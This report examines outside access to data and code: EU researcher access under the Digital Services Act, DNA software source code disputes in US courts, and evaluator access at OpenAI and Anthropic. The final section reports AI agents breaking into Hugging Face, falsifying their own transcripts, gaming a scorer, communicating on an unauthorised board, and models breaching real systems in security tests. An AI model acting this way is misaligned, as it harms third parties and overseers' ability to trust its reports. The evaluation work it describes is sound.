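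The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), supports a much broader reading. Its examples of data that researchers can request include the posts that individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of experiments with new features, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. Some of this is effectively a recommender's training data. The examples don't mention source code or weights, which a company would almost certainly call trade secrets. A researcher requesting either would have to explain why records of the system's behaviour were not enough.

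Regulators can get more access than researchers. According to a recital of the Act, they may require "training data and algorithms" where appropriate, and Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a company's databases and algorithms. These passages don't mention weights either, but a learned recommender's weights contain the rule it applies, so the Commission would have a good case for seeing them. It may use what it learns only to check compliance with the Act, and must take account of trade secrets.

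### Who qualifies

A vetted researcher must belong to a research organisation, normally a university or nonprofit institute. Civil society organisations can qualify if they do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A newsroom like Lighthouse Reports would probably need an academic partner. Applicants do not have to be based in the EU.

Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must show that they need the specific data they request for the period they request. Approval covers one project, and a researcher comparing two platforms must apply separately for each.

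Vetted researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, or how well a company's measures against those risks work. Under the Act, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. That is broad, but a researcher who wanted the same data to test a general theory of friendship would have to connect the work to a systemic risk.

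### One application, step by step

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video app with its EU base in Ireland recommends videos promoting extreme dieting to teenagers. The company says a filter it introduced in March has halved the problem.

The team first has to consider whether public data would be enough. A view count does not show how old the viewers were or whether the recommender had picked the video for them, so the team needs records that only the company has.

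Next the team must describe data it has never seen. The company has to publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it omits. The team asks for records from February to April for 20,000 randomly chosen accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds: each recommended video, how long the user watched it, and any label moderators had attached. It also asks about an experiment in which the company left the filter off for a random group of accounts. It doesn't ask for names or exact birth dates, which makes the request easier to defend as proportionate.

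The team submits all this through an EU portal, either directly to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, or to the Dutch coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and passes the file to Ireland. The Irish regulator then has 80 working days, about four months, to refuse with reasons or send the company a "reasoned request". It can take longer if it explains the delay. The request sets out which data the company must provide, by when and how.

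The company has 15 days to ask for a change, and it can do so only if it does not have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. For example, if the records include the score that the recommender gave each video, the company might fear that a leak would help a rival copy its system, and offer each video's position in the feed instead. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. It might well agree, since positions are enough to measure what teenagers saw. If the team needed the scores, the regulator could keep them in the request and tighten the security conditions. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can affect how a company provides data but do not automatically justify a refusal.

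A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, although the regulator may decline to take part. If every step took the full time allowed, the team would wait nearly eight months from application to the end of mediation, and a court case could add to that. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an article by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq, notes that a platform that thinks a researcher has no right to any data may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, which have tight deadlines.

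Suppose the data show that dieting videos made up 0.6% of the recommendations to teenagers in February and 0.3% in April, but that the April figure was 0.4% among accounts without the filter. The filter therefore cut exposure by only a quarter, from 0.4% to 0.3%, even though the overall fall seems to support the company's claim. Something else caused the rest of the fall, perhaps a change in what people were posting. Nobody could have separated the two effects using public data.

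The team still could not change one attribute at a time, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model, because the records show only what the recommender did for real teenagers. The team would have to run the model to find out what it would have shown one of them if she had skipped a single video.

### Working in a secure environment

The regulator chooses how researchers access the data. The company might send less sensitive files through an interface. For teenagers' viewing histories, the regulator would probably require a secure processing environment, from which researchers cannot freely copy data.

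The company or a third party may operate the secure processing environment. The operator has to give each researcher a personal login, allow access only to the data in the regulator's request, provide enough computing power and keep logs of who did what. The company must supply codebooks and other documentation, and cannot ban standard analytical software or impose its own deletion rules unless the request allows it.

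The logs protect users by helping to trace leaks. But if a company runs the environment, it could also use them to see which questions the researchers are asking, months before publication. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to stop logging its evaluators, but the DSA's delegated act has no such option for researchers. Having a third party run the environment would reduce the problem.

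Researchers also have to trust that the company has delivered complete data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. Researchers can compare the data with public figures or with records donated by volunteers, which may expose a large omission but would probably miss a small one. The Commission could check the company's own databases if it had reason to suspect that data was missing.

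By mid-September 2026, no vetted researcher had accessed such an environment under Article 40(4), so how well all this works can still be judged only from the rules.

### The first applications

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague the same day. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including videos that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. They received a refusal on 19 February 2026 (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*).

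The application failed on five of the seven criteria. All the team's members worked at Dutch universities, but the team had not proved its affiliation because the documents were not in English or Irish, the languages the Irish regulator accepts. The regulator also wanted more information on commercial independence, data security, the need for the data and time frames, and what the team would publish. By elimination, the application passed on funding and purpose, so the regulator did not reject the topic.

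Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but it was a request for a legal decision that someone could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They had also applied before the Irish and Dutch authorities published much of their guidance, so later applicants should find it easier. But small universities may not have all these staff, and the process could favor institutions with good lawyers.

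Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a talk on 16 September that coordinators had not yet approved any applications, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). By then the 80 working days for a decision had run out, or nearly run out, for all 49, so each applicant should have received a refusal or a notice of delay.

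It is hard to say how much of this is the regulators' fault. According to Weller, coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval. The questions may save some applications that the regulator would otherwise refuse, as it did with the Romanian study, but a team studying an election may get its data long after the vote. Ireland's regulator does most of the work, and Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that every badly prepared application lengthens the queue.

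### Enforcement over public data

Nearly all enforcement so far concerns the public-data channel, which started earlier. In 2024 the Commission asked 17 platforms how they were complying, as the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung noted in an early study of the obstacles researchers faced.

The Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The fine also covered two unrelated breaches involving X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive. X has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court.

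The Commission would normally have published the decision itself, but on 28 January 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released an inconsistently redacted copy and called it a "secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the release as part of a years-long campaign to portray EU digital regulation as censorship. The label is a poor fit for the part of the decision about researchers, since letting people study posts doesn't require X to remove any.

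Bruns also reports that X rejected about three quarters of the access applications it received, while TikTok approved about three quarters. These figures are rough because some of the evidence comes from researchers who chose to report their experiences. A high approval rate doesn't guarantee useful data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta made access to public data too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can still respond to preliminary findings. Goanta and Iamnitchi also describe TikTok's research interface as mysteriously incomplete. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping platform, avoided a decision on researcher access by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

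Researchers can also sue for data themselves. In February 2025, shortly before the German election, a Berlin court issued an urgent order requiring X to give public data to Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that studies elections. X contested the order, and the dispute continued long after the vote.

### Can platforms trust researchers with the data?

During the drafting of the delegated act, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them negligently, and they wanted researchers to be accountable for any mishandling. There was a famous precedent in the 2010s, when an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Viewing histories can be more revealing than anything in that quiz, since they may show that someone is pregnant,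 depressed or gay.

Researchers replied that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers. That is a good answer for public posts, since it is hard to see why a company should trust an advertiser more than a university. It is much weaker for a teenager's viewing history. There, the better answer is that a regulator examines the security plan, chooses the environment and can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, checks that were absent when Cambridge Analytica got its data.

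The security argument also has some merit. Records of how a platform detects spam or fake accounts would help people evade detection, as would the classifier cut-offs that X withholds from its published code. Under the Act, a company cannot simply refuse a request on security grounds and must propose an alternative. It is not yet clear whether regulators will accept weak alternatives.

Because a vetted team must keep the data secret, it cannot share them with a journal's reviewers, so nobody outside the team can directly check its results. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such studies may need new forms of peer review. Another team could apply for the same data, since the portal will publish a summary of each approved request and its conditions. But the new team would have to repeat the whole procedure, and the company might have deleted the records by then.

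### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. The extra duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation, so around December 2026.

Researchers will then be able to apply for some of the data that the AI Act does not entitle them to. A team could request data on how often ChatGPT directed users to unreliable sites when they searched for information about an election. OpenAI might object that requests about conversations without a web search fall outside the designation, and no coordinator has yet had to decide whether they do. ChatGPT conversations are among the most private data any company holds, so a regulator would have good reason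 to insist on a secure environment and a small sample.

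## DNA-analysis software in US courts: source code for defence experts

A defendant in an American criminal case who wants to examine the software behind the evidence has to persuade a judge to allow it. Many of these disputes concern programs that analyse mixtures of DNA, such as the traces several people leave on a gun. Judges have usually refused to give defence experts access to the source code. When a federal judge in New York granted access in 2016, the expert found a function that the city's laboratory had never disclosed.

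### From a DNA mixture to a number

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If a swab shows five alleles at one locus, at least three people probably contributed to it, but the result doesn't show which alleles came from the same person. With very small traces, the test can also miss an allele or pick up a stray one.

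Analysts working by hand often cannot interpret such mixtures. Probabilistic genotyping software compares two explanations of the data and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person contributed instead

A ratio above 1 suggests that the defendant's DNA is in the mixture, and a ratio below 1 suggests that it is not. A ratio of 1,000 does not make the defendant 1,000 times more likely to be guilty, and it cannot show how the DNA got there. In court, New York's laboratory described a ratio from 1 to 10 as "limited" support, up to 100 as "moderate", up to 1,000 as "strong", and anything higher as "very strong".

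The software calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together. Suppose a program uses only four loci and gets 8, 5, 10 and 0.05. The last figure is low because the defendant has an allele that doesn't appear in the mixture. The product is 20, which counts as moderate support. If the programmer assumed that the test often misses alleles, the last figure might rise to 0.2 and the product to 80. If the program left out the fourth locus, the product would be 400, and the jury would hear that the support was strong.

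People write these rules, as they did for BOSCO, so the source code shows which choices they made.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017. For years the office successfully opposed defence requests to see the source code, even under a protective order that would keep it confidential. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* in July 2016 that the code was relevant to whether the evidence was admissible. She ordered the office to give the code to the defence under a protective order.

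Nathan Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. It added up the frequencies of the alleles seen at a locus in each of four population groups. If the total reached 97% in any group, the program removed that locus from the calculation without mentioning the removal in its report. A defendant with one of the rare remaining alleles would fit the mixture badly at that locus, so removing it could discard evidence in the defendant's favour. In other cases, the removal could discard evidence against a defendant.

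*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, a 2019 paper by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams and two defence lawyers, reconstructs how the function came to be added to FST. The laboratory put FST into service in April 2011, withdrew it almost immediately, and brought back a modified version in June. Allele frequencies at a locus should never add up to more than 100%, but they sometimes did. Removing the locus avoided the problem without solving it. The laboratory did not tell the state commission that had approved FST about the change. Its assistant director, Eugene Lien, defended this in a 2017 affidavit, stating that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

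Adams's findings were still under the protective order, so other defendants could not use them. ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order, and she did in October 2017. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* announced that the code was on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and that two defence experts' affidavits were available unredacted.

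### How much did the function matter?

Publication allowed Matthews and colleagues to make the first comparison of FST's results with the function switched on and off. They used the 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study, which tested FST on samples whose contributors were known. The function removed at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures (23.7%), which makes Lien's defence hard to accept.

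The effect on the results was much smaller. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA, the verbal label changed in 36. Three of these changed from a correct inclusion to a false exclusion, and one changed from a false exclusion to a correct inclusion. The team also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. By the paper's count, the function turned five correct exclusions into false inclusions and four false inclusions into correct exclusions. There were 23 false inclusions in the 28,000 comparisons both with and without the function.

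Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. That may be true of the ratios in general, but the function hardly changed how many innocent people FST wrongly included. Even so, a few people would have faced evidence that an unmodified program would not have produced, and they had no way to find out.

### TrueAllele and the shooting in Jersey City

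Unlike FST, which belonged to a city, TrueAllele is a commercial product of Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. In 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett and another man after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Analysts using traditional methods had linked Pickett to DNA on a ski mask but could not interpret the swabs from the guns. Cybergenetics ran the data through TrueAllele and identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver.

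Mark Perlin, co-founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the prosecution at a hearing on whether the company's TrueAllele software was reliable enough for a trial. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered an inspection under video surveillance, with a pen and paper and a $1 million penalty for any breach. It later relaxed some conditions. The opinion of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) gives the two sides' final positions.

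| Term | Prosecution's offer | Defence proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Supervised visit to the prosecutor's office | Stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics |
| Notes | Handwritten only; no copies or photographs | Notes and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Tools | Viewing the code | Any software needed for the review |
| Breach | Automatic $1 million liability, even for negligence, and $3 million of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

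Perlin estimated that reading TrueAllele's code, about 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He offered this as a reason the code would be of little use to the defence, but the judges took it as proof that looking at a screen and taking notes by hand was not a meaningful review.

In February 2021 the Appellate Division ordered the trial judge to give the defence the code under a suitable protective order, along with design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. Defendants must show a particular need to get this material, and judges must consider how specific the request is and how to protect the company. Adams's detailed declaration persuaded the court that Pickett had met the test.

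The judges relied heavily on a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report had called for independent checks of both the scientific method and whether the software carried it out correctly. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had done the software check for TrueAllele. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had co-written six of these and advised on the seventh. Eighteen courts had refused access to the code, but many had simply followed a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that relied on two of Perlin's studies.

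Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider on 16 February. The trial judge issued a protective order on 1 March, and a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later, according to Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*. It is unclear how the case ended or whether anyone completed a review. Elsewhere, defence experts whom Cybergenetics had first limited to pen and paper won an electronic copy that they could run and test, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

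### Does a protective order answer the trade-secret objection?

Perlin told the court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them. Cybergenetics had published its method but not the code that implemented it. Its objection is stronger than the Spanish government's objection to releasing the code of BOSCO, which the government owned and did not sell. Cybergenetics could lose its business if its code leaked, and the same few experts review the code of several competing programs.

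The court replied that companies in patent disputes regularly show their code to each other's experts under court orders. A model order used by the federal court in Northern California, which hears some of the most valuable patent cases, lets experts print parts of the code. It sets no automatic fine, but anyone who leaks the code risks punishment for contempt of court. Such orders remove most of the commercial risk, and a company that sells evidence for murder trials can reasonably accept the rest. New Jersey's attorney general also conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution.

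Protective orders can also disadvantage defendants, because an expert who finds a fault in one case may be unable to mention it in the next. Adams told the *Pickett* court that in 2015 he had found potential problems in STRmix, a competing program from New Zealand and Australia, that he could not have learned about from any other source. When he testified about STRmix in another case, earlier agreements prevented him from describing what he had found, and he could only hint at it. The judge gave the hints little credit and had no good alternative, since nobody could test the claim.

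### Can validation find the faults?

Vendors and prosecutors argue that the best way to test a program is to run it on DNA mixtures with known contributors and count its mistakes. They say that reading the code is slow and that a badly written program can still give correct answers. Defence experts reply that no study can cover every kind of mixture, that each new version may introduce a new fault, and that checking the answers cannot show whether the program follows the method its makers described in court.

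The FST case mostly supports the defence's argument for access to source code. The laboratory had validated an earlier version of the software, and the courts, the state commission and the defence learned of the change only because Adams read the code. Testing could also have revealed it, since running the 439 mixtures through the old and new versions would have shown different results for almost a quarter of them. But outsiders didn't have both versions and didn't know there was anything to compare.

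The STRmix example supports the vendors' position, because testing found the program's errors before the company had to reveal its code. The Appellate Division first wrote that analysts discovered the errors after the code was revealed, but later in the same opinion it accepted that testing came first. Two weeks after the decision, STRmix (2021) published a correction of what it called incorrect statements in briefs supporting Pickett. Still, one of the errors had been in the program since 2012, and laboratories had used the program in criminal cases for nearly three years by the time the error became public in 2015.

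An older New Jersey case gives code review stronger support. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest breathalyser to disclose its code, and outside reviewers found significant errors. They found these errors even though a breathalyser is much easier to validate than DNA software, because testers can compare its readings with blood samples.

There is no true value to check a likelihood ratio against, so a validation study can show that a program rarely includes the wrong person, but not whether a ratio of 10 billion should have been 10 million. Comparing several programs helps, because independent teams are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, although they may share a mistaken assumption about biology. Many programs, for instance, assume that the contributors to a sample are unrelated. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence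 from a comforter that six relatives had used, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. One reason was gaps in what the laboratory was able to analyse, which reading the code would not have closed.

The record supports giving defence experts the source code, a working copy of the software and the change log together, so that they can see what changed and measure the effect. It doesn't support the claim that experts can find serious faults only by reading the code.

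### Rulings since *Pickett*

Few courts have followed *Pickett*. Cybergenetics lists 24 cases in which courts dealt with requests for TrueAllele's code or discussed it. The list shows a protective order in only two of them, *Pickett* and a Virginia case. It omits *United States v. Ellis*, a federal case in Pennsylvania in which experts reviewed the code in 2022 before the defendant pleaded guilty. A Georgia court refused access in February 2026. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that, by March, judges had admitted TrueAllele's results more than fifty times and all nine appeals against admission had failed.

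One of those appeals led to the most important recent ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, written by Bove (2026) for the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court held that Anderson did not need the source code to test the program. The defence already had the algorithm, a log of code changes, the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it. Cybergenetics had also run the data through five programs from other companies or researchers, which gave similar ratios.

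That last check is good evidence that TrueAllele's result in this case was not caused by a coding error, though it would have been better if someone other than Cybergenetics had done it. Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Cybergenetics put the chance of a false match this strong at about one in 146 trillion. No experiment could observe a rate that low, so the figure depends on the calculations that the defence wanted to check.

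Bove also pointed out that one of Anderson's experts had reviewed the code in *Ellis* without identifying a specific fault. This counts somewhat in TrueAllele's favour, but the expert had wanted more access than he got, and the *Ellis* protective order still applied. Anderson's lawyers could have asked the *Ellis* court to relax the order but did not.

The ruling doesn't overturn *Pickett*, because federal and state courts apply their own rules of evidence. The New Jersey judges wanted to know whether computer scientists accepted the software as reliable, while the federal judges considered only the views of forensic DNA specialists.

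In New Jersey, getting the code has not guaranteed a useful review. Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering four people, challenged STRmix. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025) describes how Adams, a defence expert, had three days with the code in November 2022 and could not get the program to run. He asked for some missing documents and received them the same day, but he still lacked a licence file. Whether he asked for further help was disputed. The judge found that he had not, noting that another defence expert with similar trouble had contacted the developers and got a working copy. The judge gave Adams's opinions minimal weight and admitted the DNA evidence. Three days is very little time to review a program of this kind, but Adams did not report the problem for eight months, and the defence could have asked the court for another visit.

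### Idaho opens its risk tools to everyone

Idaho requires openness by law for a different kind of software, the pretrial risk assessment tools that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) called Idaho the first state with such a law. Since July 2019, the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* has required everything the builder used to build or validate a tool to be "open to public inspection, auditing, and testing". Defendants can review the calculations and data behind their own scores. Builders and users cannot invoke trade secrets to block disclosure of the tool's records in a criminal or civil case.

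Unlike Pickett, a defendant in Idaho therefore does not have to show a particular need, and experts can discuss what they find. Auditors also get the data used to build the tool, but those data may include other defendants' records, so publishing them in full could create the privacy problem that Rotterdam had with its welfare files.

As first proposed, the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho House Bill 118* (2019) would have required the authorities to validate a tool as free of bias before using it and to publish the report. Lawmakers removed this requirement, one of the strongest parts of the proposal. The final law lets outsiders look for bias but does not require anyone to do so. More than seven years after it took effect, there is no known public evaluation of the law and no known audit that relied on it. The law may have discouraged vendors from selling secret tools in Idaho, or it may have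 had little effect.

The law does not cover DNA software. Representative Mark Takano proposed a federal ban on using trade-secret claims to withhold forensic software from defendants, in bills introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none passed.

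## OpenAI and Anthropic: access by invitation for outside evaluators

An evaluator who wants to examine an American company's unreleased AI model needs the company's permission, because there is usually no judge or regulator to ask for access. Corey Pickett's lawyers, by contrast, could ask a judge for TrueAllele's source code. In 2026 OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents, and Anthropic let METR read an internal report on the risks of Anthropic's models.

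### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger California's reporting rules, which cover death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which OpenAI gave outside evaluators access. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six there. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's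 models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark (the set of test tasks) had contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, but METR could not investigate those events. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

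The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

They also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution after such an attack, but it meant METR could only examine records of the model's actions, not test how it would behave in other circumstances.

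### Which conclusions the access supported

The extra visits made the findings much more reliable. At first METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that joined the attack than those that used the board for something else. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board for any purpose. This set overlapped with the first. METR learned only then that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

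To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 cannot support a much higher figure, because even if METR had traced every message, the true share could still be about 97%. OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test would miss any agent absent from both. METR saw no sign of such an omission.

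| METR's conclusion | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Board messages and transcripts | Agents also communicated elsewhere, apparently on a small scale |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers | Raw chains of thought | AI agents selected most of the passages that METR read |
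| Some falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of those examined | Transcripts | METR could have missed subtler falsification |
| Impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat | Transcripts; the benchmark authors' estimate that 30–40% of targets cannot be exploited as intended | METR could not give the main model only solvable tasks and compare |

The second and most serious doubt arises because METR relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 2 million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. But GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear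 that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. Another company's model could have repeated the analysis, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. According to METR, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

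METR also discloses that its investigators knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stand by their conclusions, but a court-appointed expert would not have had this concern.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR had not seen them beforehand and did not verify them.

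### What METR read in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, makes eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR the internal one.

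Access by invitation can shrink from one review to the next. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied other material besides its drafts. A year later, for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed this later review but did neither, though METR made minor changes after comments from the company.

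The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it first appears, because limited abilities offer protection only until models become more capable. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

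The private material made METR more sceptical on one point. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have been too reassured. Those who also read METR's review know that the examples exist and that they suggest weaker monitoring, but cannot judge how serious they are or whether METR interpreted them fairly.

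### Deeper access, more redactions

On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving "employee-like access". Work on the review had started under the earlier terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer has a veto over publication.

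In November, METR published a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. It had used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

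The public cannot settle that disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and list in general terms what was missing. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so it is a loss that no other team can examine it.

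Outside scrutiny can help even before an evaluator reaches a conclusion. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

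### Why developers hold back

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It said it made the November redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Goyal and colleagues add that even ordinary access through an interface can let people extract training data or get around a model's safeguards.

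These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public but weaker reasons to keep it from evaluators, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize or analyze it. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that auditors should be careful about relying on AI in this way.

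Brundage and colleagues also propose giving unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator could then judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only spared the company embarrassment. METR can tell readers that a redaction matters but cannot overrule it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits may reach the same conclusion but justify very different levels of confidence in it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The more confidence an audit is meant to provide, the more access it requires, which may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

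AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. At this level, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly concern a particular system. The paper recommends AAL-1 for leading AI systems generally and sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

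At the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume even less and examine the full range of the company's systems and procedures. At AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect the result. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is feasible yet.

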